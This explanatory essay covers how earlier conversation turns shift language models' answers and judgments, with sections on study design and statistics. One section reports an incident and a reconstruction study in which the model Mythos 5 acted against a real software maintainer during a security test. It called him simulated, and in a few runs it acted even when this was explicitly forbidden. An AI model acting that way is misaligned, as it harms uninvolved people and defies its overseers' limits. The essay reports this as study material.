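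### Thirty chats or one

Vo and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They put each question to a model in 30 separate chats, and then asked it 30 times in a row in a single chat, where the earlier answers stayed visible. Let *S*(*a*) be the share of separate chats in which the model gives answer *a*, and *M*(*a*) the share of turns in the long chat. Then

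B-score(*a*) = *S*(*a*) − *M*(*a*).

When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random digit, it chose 7 in about 70 percent of separate chats. In the long chat, it chose each digit about 10 percent of the time, so 7 had a B-score of about 0.6.

The questions covered nine topics, and each topic had four questions, which asked for a preference, a random choice, an easy fact and a hard fact. On the random-choice questions, the average share of GPT-4o's most frequent answer fell from 0.77 in separate chats to 0.29 in the long chat. On the preference questions, it fell from 0.89 to 0.68. Across all eight models, the average drop was 0.41 on random-choice questions and 0.27 on preference questions.

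Vo and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of a bias that the model can correct once it sees its own answers. For example, when they asked GPT-4o to pick Trump or Biden at random, it mostly chose Biden in separate chats but chose each name about half the time in the long chat. They take a near-zero score for a favorite answer to a preference question as a sign of a genuine preference. When they asked GPT-4o to vote for one of the two in an imaginary 2024 election, it chose Biden on every turn of the long chat.

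There is a simpler way to describe the score. The first turn of the long chat has no earlier answers before it, so it is equivalent to another separate chat. If *P*ₜ(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* on turn *t*, the expected B-score is

(1/30) × the sum of [*S*(*a*) − *P*ₜ(*a*)] over turns 2 to 30.

The B-score measures carryover, the average effect of the earlier turns on the later answers. A positive score means that the model gave answer *a* less often when it could see its history. This is an improvement if *a* was a bias but a loss if *a* was the correct answer, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

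### Varying answers on purpose

A random digit isn't a judgment about anything, and only the pattern over many answers can be biased. In separate chats, the model has no access to its earlier answers, so it can't adjust for having already given 7 many times. In the long chat, the earlier digits are in its context, and it can choose one that is missing. Vo and colleagues give the same explanation, writing that the model "notices it repeated 7 and chooses a different digit next time".

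A sequence can contain every digit equally often without being random. A model that counted from 0 to 9 three times would give each digit exactly 10 percent of the time, but its next answer would be predictable. A fair ten-sided die repeats the previous digit one time in ten, so only about 5 percent of 30-roll sequences contain no immediate repeat (0.9²⁹). If GPT-4o's long chats almost never contained such repeats, that would be good evidence that it was adjusting its answers to balance the digits.

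The long chat improves the answers because it gives the model information the task requires. It doesn't show that the model was impartial about digits all along, since the model would still answer 7 about 70 percent of the time in the next new chat. That rate varied with temperature, from 100 percent at zero to about 40 percent at 1.5.

The model may also vary its answers to preference questions on purpose. A person who hears the same question 30 times may wonder whether the questioner wants a new answer. Some of the nine preference questions can also reasonably be answered in different ways. Two ask for a sentence describing a mathematician or the head of a technology company, with a choice of gender or race, and another asks for a name for the user's son. A model that describes a female mathematician after several male ones hasn't changed its opinion. Part of the drop from 0.89 to 0.68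 may therefore have nothing to do with bias or preference.

### Repeating an answer without preferring it

A model can also keep giving the same answer in the long chat because it copies its earlier answers. Suppose a model picks A with probability 0.9 on the first turn and then repeats that first answer 29 times. Nine in ten long chats will consist entirely of A and the rest entirely of B. The average share of A is 0.9, the same as in separate chats, so the average B-score is zero. Even though every answer after the first is a copy, Vo and colleagues would interpret this result as a preference.

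Comparing individual chats would identify this model, because in some of them it would keep answering B. The comparison wouldn't help with GPT-4o's vote, because if every chat begins with Biden, a firm preference and pure copying both predict Biden on all 30 turns.

When told to choose at random, GPT-4o alternated between the same two names, so it wasn't blindly copying its earlier answers. But random choices should vary, while a voter who changed candidates every few seconds would seem confused. A model that did what each request implied would therefore alternate when asked for a random choice and stick with one candidate when asked for its vote, whether or not it had a preference.

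A researcher could separate preference from commitment by starting the chat with an edited transcript in which GPT-4o has already voted for Trump. If the model switched back to Biden, that would show that its preference is stronger than the pull of the earlier answer. If it stayed with Trump, its steady votes for Biden would be little evidence of a preference. The second outcome is plausible, because Gemma never changed a visible answer when given neutral advice in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

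Questions with correct answers allow a more direct comparison of the two kinds of chat. Vo and colleagues used the shares to decide whether to accept or reject four models' answers on three standard benchmarks. A rule based on the share in separate chats was right 78 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. A rule based on the share in the long chat was slightly less accurate for every model, at 75 to 79 percent, and the B-score alone was right 65 to 73 percent of the time. Adding the B-score to the separate-chat share improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The paper's larger gains on these benchmarks came from adding the B-score to the models' stated confidence, which was a poor guide on its own.

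For factual questions, independent attempts were the better evidence. Vo and colleagues suggest that repetition lets a model "demonstrate its true capabilities after some reflection", but their prompt left little room for reflection because it told the models to choose an option and put it in double braces. The long chat also contained no new facts, so the experiment is a weak test of what a useful conversation can add.

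### Giving the clean context the same information

Most real conversations add information, such as the programmer's remark about oversized discounts, and an information-matched reset restates it in the clean context. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that made this kind of comparison.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" split instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One instruction asks for a Python function that checks whether a bank balance ever drops below zero. In the split version, the user first asks for the function and then explains over several turns that the input is a list of transactions, that the balance starts at zero, and what the function should return. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

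Laban and colleagues compared three conditions: the original instruction in one message, the same instruction split into pieces over a conversation, and those pieces as a bulleted list in one message. The bulleted list is close to an information-matched reset, because it contains everything the user would reveal in the conversation but none of the model's earlier attempts. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, with ten runs of each instruction.

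On a scale where the original instruction scores 100, the bulleted list averaged 95 and the conversation averaged 61. Rewording the instruction therefore accounts for about 5 points of the 39-point loss, and spreading it over several turns accounts for the other 34.

The bulleted list did well partly because Laban and colleagues had dropped any instruction for which it scored below 80 percent of the original in preliminary runs. That was a sensible way to make sure the pieces preserved the information, but it means the 95 percent result doesn't measure how well models handle rewording in general. The scoring favored the conversation, where a model could make several attempts and received credit for the best one, so the conversation may lower performance more than the scores indicate.

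The loss probably occurs partly because models guess too early and then build on their guesses. On the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth averaged a score of 31, compared with 64 when it waited until the last fifth. But models may wait longer on problems that suit them, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Later attempts also grew longer, as if the models were adding to old solutions instead of starting again.

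In a further test, Laban and colleagues kept the conversation and added a final message that told the model its earlier solutions were wrong and restated every piece of information. Scores improved but stayed below those when everything came in a single message. Since the final message contained all the information, the earlier turns were probably still lowering the scores.

The newest models in the experiment, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, date from 2025. But in tests that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, Li and colleagues also found higher scores when the user stated all the requirements at once, so the problem has persisted into 2026.

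These results resolve much of the disagreement between people who trust the clean answer and people who trust the conversational one. A model that has seen only the first piece of an instruction can't be expected to write the right function, so the conversational answer is better in that case. But the model does better work in a clean context when that context contains the same facts as the conversation. The programmer can make the same comparison for her patch by restating the shop's rule in a clean context.

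The results of the model's own reflection are harder to match. Suppose that during the conversation the model traced the code with a discount of 120 percent and worked out that the price would become negative. This finding follows from the patch, not from outside information, but a model in a clean context might not think to try that discount. If the programmer restates the finding, she passes on part of an earlier answer, but omitting it throws away useful work. She can avoid the choice by running the code with that discount and including the output. She could also let the model reason at length in the clean context, so that it has a similar chance to find the problem.

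### Restarting when the model becomes unsure

*ERGO* turns this kind of reset into a tool that works during a conversation. It monitors the model's uncertainty through *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, the entropy at that position is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*).

With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The system averages *H* over each reply. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one turn to the next, the system prompts the model to rewrite the user's messages as a single prompt, then continues in a new chat that starts with that prompt. The rewriting step does not use the model's earlier replies.

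Khalid and colleagues tested five models on five of the tasks from Laban and colleagues' experiment. With resets, average performance was 56.6 percent higher than in the ordinary gradual conversations. GPT-4.1's score on database queries rose from 46 to 96, above the 86.5 that Laban and colleagues recorded for the bulleted list. The gains on writing table captions were much smaller, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with resets.

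Khalid and colleagues reused the earlier study's scores for ordinary conversations instead of rerunning them, so some of the difference may come from changes in the setup. This matters most for their claim that resets made performance 35.3 percent less variable. They measured variability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores on the same instruction, using three runs where Laban and colleagues had used ten. With the usual method of interpolating percentiles, a model that succeeds half the time has an expected gap of about 98 points over ten runs but only 60 over three. Using fewer runs could produce much of the reported drop in variability.

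The timing of the resets seems to matter too. With Llama 3.1 8B on function calls, resets triggered by entropy raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 for resets at random times. The entropy method also used the fewest resets. It did best on database queries as well, but there it used more than twice as many resets as the fixed schedule, so the number of resets may explain that result.

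Khalid and colleagues warn that rewriting can lose important details, especially when it happens often. A faithful rewrite could also keep a user's opinions, though the users in these tasks had none.

### Which number should the programmer report?

A model that writes correct code more often after a reset has performed better, but that doesn't make the clean answer its real judgment. Laban and colleagues could compare conditions by checking whether the solutions were correct, whereas the programmer's colleague asked what the model thinks, which can't be checked against an answer key.

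The same conversation can produce different answers on different runs, so there is no single conversational answer to compare with the clean one. Laban and colleagues found a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same gradual conversation, roughly twice the gap for a single message. The gap was still about 30 points at temperature zero, because small differences in early replies lead to different conversations. This supports the view that researchers should report distributions of answers and name the context of each.

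That view isn't much help if it's extended to mean that no context is a better choice than any other. As Ellis argued about test conditions, an average depends on which contexts a researcher includes. For example, a set full of impatient programmers would give a higher approval rate than a set of neutral ones.

The purpose of the question can determine which rate to use. If the programmer wants a second opinion on the patch, she should use the clean rate with the shop's rule included, because her hopes and the model's first approval shouldn't count as evidence. If her company wants to know how many faulty patches will pass its review chats, it needs the conversational rate, which includes the effect of earlier turns. Neither rate is the model's judgment in general, so "the model approves this patch 80 percent of the time" is incomplete without the context.

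### When a model's answer and its actions disagree

Asking a model for its judgment may not reveal what it will do, even when the context is the same. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model acted against a real software maintainer who had no part in the test, while stating that this person was a simulated part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

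In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in a simulation. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was real and outside the test. From the same summary, they either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer.

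With about four added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued in every observed run, even with all 16 statements. When the summary also had a section explicitly prohibiting action against the maintainer, Mythos 5 still acted against the maintainer in 3 of 25 runs.

The direct question followed the same account of the task, the plan and the earlier work, so it was not asked in a clean context. The gap between answers and actions therefore can't be due to the model seeing its history in only one case. The two cases differed in whether the model had to answer a question or carry on working.

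The size of the gap depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where, when asked, they said continuing would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

One explanation is that a direct question prompts the model to consider an issue it may overlook while working. Among runs where a model continued the harmful action, only 11 to 57 percent, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. If this explanation is right, the model could recognize the harm but often didn't check for it.

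Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that "motivated reasoning" also played a part. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for saying the maintainer was simulated, and all the invalid reasons they identified supported the conclusion that let it continue. They also suggest that its training to behave well may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They call the evidence about training indirect because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

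The model might also have treated the whole task as a game but taken the direct question at face value. Only 9 percent of Mythos 5's runs included written reasoning about whether the tool results were simulated, which counts against this explanation. But written reasoning can be incomplete, and it is one of the study's main sources of evidence.

The stated judgment wasn't stable either. In 25 runs with all 16 statements, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the work went on, it more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that acting against this person would help with the task. The new evidence didn't justify this change. A second model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed the tool results and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. The shift looks like conversational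 momentum that came from the model's own actions instead of its earlier answers.

Mythos 5 answered direct questions correctly, so it had enough information to recognize the harm. This doesn't show that its stated view was its real judgment and its conduct was a lapse, because the same model produced both with the same history. A reset wouldn't necessarily close the gap between a model's stated view and its conduct. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, a milder gap between judging responsibility and acting on it remained when each question had its own context.

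Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, never continued the harmful action in the reconstruction. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected its alignment was being tested, so its behavior there may not predict how it behaves elsewhere.

If the programmer lets a coding agent merge patches by itself, asking it in a clean context whether a faulty patch is safe won't show whether it would merge that patch at the end of a long task. To find out, she would have to give it a long task in a copy of the project, where a bad merge can't reach customers, and see whether it merges the patch.

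## How should a study with context resets be designed and analysed?

Suppose the programmer wants to know why the model approves a patch more often at the end of a conversation than in a clean context. She can copy the conversation, edit the copies, and ask the same question at the end of each one. Each edited copy is a *branch*. If the model's answers in two branches differ by more than chance, the cause must be the difference in the branches' text.

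Take another discount patch with the same history as the first: an early approval, the remark about oversized discounts and the hope of shipping before lunch. The programmer prepares six branches:

| Branch | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| A | The question alone |
| B | The question and the fact about oversized discounts |
| D | The full conversation with the model's earlier approval hidden |
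| C | The full conversation |
| E | The full conversation with a rejection in place of the approval |
| F | The same text as B, after an unrelated conversation as long as the real one |

A is a clean context and B is an information-matched reset. The question includes the patch and has the same wording in every branch.

### Building the branches

To hide the approval in D, she has to delete the message that gives it and edit any later lines that reveal it, such as the model's "Now that the patch is ready, let's add tests" or the programmer's "Glad you like it". If those lines stay, the comparison between C and D will understate the effect of the approval.

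Branch E tests whether the content of the earlier verdict matters. If the model approves the patch as often after a rejection as after an approval, it isn't sticking to its verdict. Instead, seeing any earlier verdict may change how strict it is, as even a balanced history of judgments did in Temkit's experiment. If the approval rate is lower in E than in D, the model is following the verdict it sees. The programmer should copy a real rejection of the patch from a run of branch A, because a model might treat an invented one differently from its own writing.

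Branch F tests whether a long context changes the answer regardless of its content. If length doesn't matter, F and B should have the same approval rate. The unrelated conversation shouldn't include verdicts on other code, because those could change how strict the model is. The programmer should also measure length in the model's tokens. Li and colleagues matched their placeholder text to the original replies by counting words, but the token counts still differed substantially in a later check on Qwen3-14B.

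She also needs new answers in every branch, including C. The answer in her original chat is a poor baseline because it may be the reason she chose this conversation. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they replaced single replies in conversations that had gone badly. The edited conversations scored an average of 0.148 higher than the recorded ones. For 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, they also reran the later turns without the edit, and the edited versions averaged only 0.085 higher than those reruns. The two averages cover different conversations, but a conversation chosen for its bad result tends to score higher when rerun, even without an edit.

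A researcher must also decide whether the user may react to the edit. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) allows this. It finds the first seriously concerning chatbot message in each simulated mental health conversation, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite it to be safer, and generates the following turns from both versions. This measures the message's total effect, including its effect on what the user says next. Li and colleagues replayed the user's recorded messages unchanged, which excludes any effect through the user's replies. The programmer's branches also exclude it, since they differ only in text that already exists.

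### Splitting the increase into parts

Suppose the approval rates are 0.30 in A, 0.45 in B, 0.50 in D and 0.75 in C. The total increase from A to C is then

*p*(C) − *p*(A) = [*p*(B) − *p*(A)] + [*p*(D) − *p*(B)] + [*p*(C) − *p*(D)]

0.45 = 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.25.

The new fact accounts for 0.15 of the increase, the rest of the conversation for 0.05, and the model's own visible approval for 0.25. More than half of the increase therefore comes from the approval, which contains no new information about the patch.

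The smaller parts are harder to interpret. "The rest of the conversation" covers the programmer's eagerness, the model's other replies, the length of the context and any useful detail missing from her one-sentence restatement. The 0.15 may include an effect of adding any sentence, since Shnaidman found that even a neutral summary changed some models' answers. Adding an irrelevant fact of the same length to branch A would measure that effect.

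This split also depends on the order in which the programmer adds the parts. Suppose she tests another context with only her first question, the approval and the repeated question, and the model approves the patch in 40 percent of runs.

| | Approval hidden | Approval visible |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rest of the conversation, including the new fact | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| With the rest of the conversation | 0.50 | 0.75 |

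The approval raises the rate by 0.10 if she adds it first and by 0.25 if she adds it last, with everything else accounting for the remaining 0.35 and 0.20 respectively. The two influences *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Here, 0.15 of the increase appears only when both are present, perhaps because an approval carries more weight once the user has welcomed it. No calculation can assign that 0.15 to one influence alone, so crediting the approval with 0.175, the average of the two orders, is only a convention.

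Which figure to use can depend on the purpose of the study. The relevant effect is 0.25 if the programmer is considering deleting the approval from her real chats, while 0.10 is the better guide if she is considering mentioning it in an otherwise clean context. Limits on the scale can also create what looks like an interaction. If D had been 0.90, the visible approval could have added at most 0.10, however strongly it influenced the model. Log-odds have no such ceiling, so it helps to repeat the analysis with them.

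### More runs or more patches?

With *n* runs in each branch, the 95 percent interval for the difference between two rates is approximately

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

For C and D with 50 runs each, the standard error is √(0.1875/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.094, so the visible approval has an effect of about 0.25 ± 0.18. The estimates for the new fact (0.15 ± 0.19) and the rest of the conversation (0.05 ± 0.20) are less certain, and both intervals include zero. Halving an interval takes four times as many runs, and estimating the 0.05 effect to within ±0.05 would take about 765 runs per branch.

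The formula also fails when a rate is near 0 or 1. If the model approves the patch in all 50 runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if another rejection were impossible. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, would run from 0.93 to 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against the simple formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.)

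All of these intervals describe one patch. A thousand more runs would show very precisely how the conversation affects the model's judgment of this patch, but they wouldn't show whether it has the same effect on others. For that, the programmer needs more patches, each with its own branches. Suppose she tests *N* patches, with *R* runs per branch for each. If the true effect varies between patches with variance σ², and *v* is the sampling variance of the difference between one run in C and one in D, the variance of the average effect is

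(σ² + *v*/*R*) / *N*.

More runs shrink only *v*/*R*, while more patches shrink the whole expression. In the example, *v* is 0.1875 + 0.25, or 0.4375. Suppose also that the effect has a standard deviation of 0.20 across patches, so σ² is 0.04. The programmer can then spend 1,000 runs per branch in several ways:

| Patches | Runs per branch for each patch | 95% interval for the average effect |
|---|---|---|
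| 20 | 50 | ± 0.10 |
| 200 | 5 | ± 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | ± 0.04 |

With 20 patches, even unlimited runs would only narrow the interval to ± 0.09.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit for ordinary test scores in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80 percent of the problems, so repeating a problem added little information. For the median model, unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 percent. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. The study used a low temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably help more at higher temperatures.

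A study that compares branches may need more repeats than this suggests. Each patch serves as its own control, so stable differences in how good the patches are cancel out, and random variation makes up a larger share of what remains. Repeats also save money when each conversation takes work to prepare. Zhou and colleagues' cost formula, applied to this comparison, gives a best number of repeats of

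*R* = √[(*v*/σ²) × (cost of preparing a patch / cost of one run in both branches)].

If producing a new patch and its conversation takes ten times the resources of one pair of runs, *R* is √(10.9 × 10), or about 10. The programmer can estimate *v* and σ² from a small pilot with two or three runs per branch.

### Patches that share a source

Ten patches from one project may all suit the same habits of the model, and then they tell the programmer less than ten patches from separate projects. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. If each source supplies *m* items, and ρ is the correlation between results for two items from the same source, the variance of the average is

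1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times as large as it would be for independent items. With 200 patches, ten from each of 20 projects, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9. The 200 patches are then about as informative as 105 independent ones. For the programmer's purpose, ρ is the correlation between the *effects* of the conversation on two patches from the same project, which may be much smaller than the correlation between their approval rates.

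*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how large the loss can be. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made by putting different names and numbers into fixed templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 of these problems and scored Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small older model, on them. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, nominal 95 percent intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score in only 51 percent of draws.

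The loss was smaller for the real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, where two bugs from the same project have less in common than two versions of one template. Still, 40 tasks from two projects were only about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random.

The usual remedy is to resample whole sources when computing the interval, so that all the patches from a project are included or left out together. This works poorly with few sources. In Qiu's tests, such intervals contained the true score 85 percent of the time with ten templates, 53 percent with two projects and never with one, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. With fewer, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier data and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect.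 On the ten-template draws, this brought coverage to between 93 and 98 percent for the average success rate, but coverage was too low for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

Reusing an item has the same effect as a shared source. Temkit's 8,387 bias scores came from only 63 items, and it estimates that the scores were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. The conversation can also be a shared source. If the programmer pastes 200 patches into the same ten turns, she has tested only one conversation, and a different user's tone might have had a different effect. She should vary the conversations as well.

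### Does "no significant difference" show a stable judgment?

The difference between B and D was 0.05 ± 0.20, which isn't statistically significant. The data are also compatible with an increase of 0.25, so they don't show that the rest of the conversation has no effect. A study with only a few runs would almost always find "no significant difference", however unstable the model was.

To support a claim of stability, the programmer can use an *equivalence test*. Before she sees the results, she sets a margin, the largest difference she is willing to ignore. The test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), gives the same result as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Here that interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21.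 With a margin of 0.10 either way, she has shown neither a difference nor equivalence, and she needs more data.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides an example of this from essay scoring. The study tested whether replacing a model with a newer version left its agreement with human scores unchanged, within a margin of 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When Llama 4 replaced Llama 3.3, the 90 percent interval for the change in agreement ran from −0.013 to 0.030. Because the interval included zero but extended past the margin, the result showed neither a clear change nor equivalence.

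The opposite can happen in a large study. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models, including Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, so the languages were equivalent under the study's margin of 10. A reader who cares about a four-point difference would disagree, so the choice of margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set its margin at 3 points out of 100, partly because this was smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters, and also reported results for margins of 5 and 7. The programmer could base her margin on how many extra faulty patches her company could tolerate.

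Equivalence usually takes many more runs than people expect. If the true difference is zero, the number of runs per branch needed for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within a margin *M* is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *v* / *M*².

With both rates near one half, *v* is about 0.5, so the programmer would need about 430 runs per branch for a margin of 0.10 and 1,700 for a margin of 0.05. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives tables based on a similar formula, but with 0.842 in place of 1.282. That value accounts for the estimate being too far off in only one direction. When the true difference is zero, the estimate can be too high or too low, so Singh's sample sizes give about a 60 percent chance of success instead of the intended 80.

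Singh's broader point still holds. The study examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, one stored with less numerical precision, performed as well as the original. None used a numerical margin set in advance.

Equivalent averages can also hide changes in individual judgments. Singh compared models with their compressed versions in 1,707 pairs of test results. In 145 pairs the two versions had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the same way, a conversation could raise the approval rate by 20 points for half of the patches and lower it by 20 for the other half without changing the average. The programmer should report how much the effect varies between patches, after subtracting the variation due to random sampling.

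### Context as a source of variance

Classical test theory puts everything that makes repeated scores differ into a single error term. *Generalizability theory* divides the variation among several sources, called *facets*, such as the wording of a prompt, the model that gives the score and the run. A researcher can then see which facet adds the most variation and include more levels of it.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains the method with simulated data. Three imaginary models rate 120 short texts by language learners, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each combination. The variance of the scores divides into these components:

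| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between texts | 1.089 |
| Some prompts or models are stricter on every text | 0.139 |
| Prompts and models rank the texts differently | 0.278 |
| Variation between runs, and anything left over | 0.108 |

If a researcher uses one prompt and one model, that combination's peculiar ranking of the texts repeats in every run. It therefore counts as stable, and the agreement between runs is

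(1.089 + 0.278) / (1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108) = 0.93.

If other prompts and models would have been equally acceptable, the peculiar rankings count as error. The *generalizability coefficient* is then

1.089 / (1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108) = 0.74.

Both calculations use the same scores. The 0.93 indicates how consistently this model with this prompt would rank the texts if run again, and the 0.74 indicates how consistently another reasonable choice of model and prompt would give the same ranking. Counting differences in strictness as error lowers the result to 0.67, which is the figure to use when a score must pass a fixed mark.

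The components also show how to allocate runs. In Kishore's example, five runs per text with one combination of prompt and model raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, whereas four runs per text, one for each pairing of two prompts with two models, raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances for illustration, so they don't show how large these effects are in real models.

Sunkavalli's study used real ratings from twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Amazon's Nova Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which each scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times. Differences between essays and their topics made up about 60 percent of the variance. Differences in the models' overall strictness made up 16.7 percent, disagreements between models about particular essays 14.3 percent, and variation between runs 7.8 percent. These components imply agreement of about 0.91 between runs of a single model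 and a generalizability coefficient of about 0.72 across models, close to the figures in Kishore's invented example. The shares depend on the sample, which was chosen to cover the full range of human scores, and on the temperature of 0.7, which caused much of the variation between runs.

Neither study varied the earlier conversation, but context can enter the analysis as another facet. Suppose a model rates many patches from 1 to 10, each in several different conversations and several runs. The rating of one patch in one conversation is

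*X* = overall average + patch + context + (patch × context) + run.

The context term is a shift that affects all patches equally, such as a friendly conversation that raises every rating by a point. The patch × context term covers effects on particular patches, such as an earlier approval that raises only the approved patch's rating. Suppose the variances are 1.0 for patches, 0.1 for contexts, 0.2 for patch × context and 0.1 for runs. Agreement between runs in one conversation is 1.2/1.3, or 0.92, but the generalizability coefficient across conversations is 1.0/1.3, or 0.77. Five runs in the same conversation would raise the coefficient only to 0.82, while one run in each of five conversations would raise it to 0.94.

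This analysis treats context as a *random* facet, meaning that the conversations are a sample from a larger pool. The programmer would need it to make a claim about how the model rates patches in her colleagues' chats in general, and she should draw the conversations at random from real ones. Branches A to F are levels of a *fixed* facet, because she chose each of them to answer a particular question. For these she should report the differences between branches instead of a variance.

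A random facet needs more than a few levels. Kishore's estimate of 0.077 for differences in strictness between three models had a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 4.1. An estimate based on three or four conversations would be about as imprecise. For yes-or-no verdicts, the researcher should also use a statistical model built for binary data, because the variance between runs depends on the approval rate.

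### What an internal-consistency coefficient describes

Some evaluators try to measure a judge's reliability from a single round of scoring, using a coefficient of *internal consistency*. These coefficients show how closely the items on a test go together. One of the oldest, KR-20, applies to items scored 0 or 1:

KR-20 = [*K*/(*K* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total scores)],

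where *K* is the number of items. This is the coefficient that Zhu found to be 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on science answers and 0.523 for error-free labels.

The error-free value depends only on how Zhu built the answers, not on the judges. Each answer contained about 55 percent of its ten checklist items, so the item variances sum to about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 2.48. The correct totals had a variance of about 4.67. The formula then gives (10/9) × (1 − 2.48/4.67) = 0.52. Zhu could have raised the coefficient just by including more answers that were very good or very bad.

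The formula has terms for items and totals but none for the judge, so the judge's mistakes can raise or lower the coefficient. If Haiku 4.5 had made its mistakes independently, the coefficient would have dropped to about 0.47. But the mistakes tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the items look more closely related and raised the coefficient again. The near match with 0.523 is therefore partly a coincidence. In Zhu's simulations, the coefficient was 0.451 for a judge with a 10 percent error rate on one set of answers, and 0.457 for a judge with twice that error rate on a more varied set.

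This matters if a researcher compares coefficients between a clean context and a conversation. If a friendly conversation pushes most ratings toward the top of the scale, ratings differ less between patches, so the coefficient can fall even if the model is no more erratic. The coefficient can also rise if an early verdict pulls later ones in the same direction.

More elaborate coefficients have the same weakness. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) changes the judge's prompt by adding typos, line breaks and synonyms, which does test the judge. But it also treats a model as basically unfit to judge if its reliability is below 0.7. Zhu objects that this reliability also depends on how much the rated samples differ in quality, so a capable judge could fall below 0.7 on similar samples.

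Zhu recommends computing any such coefficient on correct labels as well, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. Without correct labels, a researcher can vary the wording of the instructions and estimate how much of the variance the wording causes. Three wordings are too few, because in simulated studies of that size the resulting coefficient ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 even though the true variances never changed. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings.

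### What to report

A model can change in the middle of a study. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, on a scale of 1,000. If the programmer ran branch A before such an update and branch C after it, she would mistake the effect of the update for an effect of the conversation. She should run the branches mixed in random order. She can also rescore the same few patches at intervals to detect a change. For four of the five version changes in Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays would have had at least an 86 percent chance of detecting the change.

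The rule that turns a reply into a verdict also affects the result. When Singh changed only the software that extracted answers from one model's replies, the model's measured accuracy on a mathematics test went from 23 to 57 percent. Leaving out replies with no verdict that the software can read can also hide a problem. In Zhu's experiment, the software couldn't read the output for 30 of the 210 answers. The error rate was 4.7 percent without those answers, and would be 18.3 percent if every missing verdict counted as a mistake.

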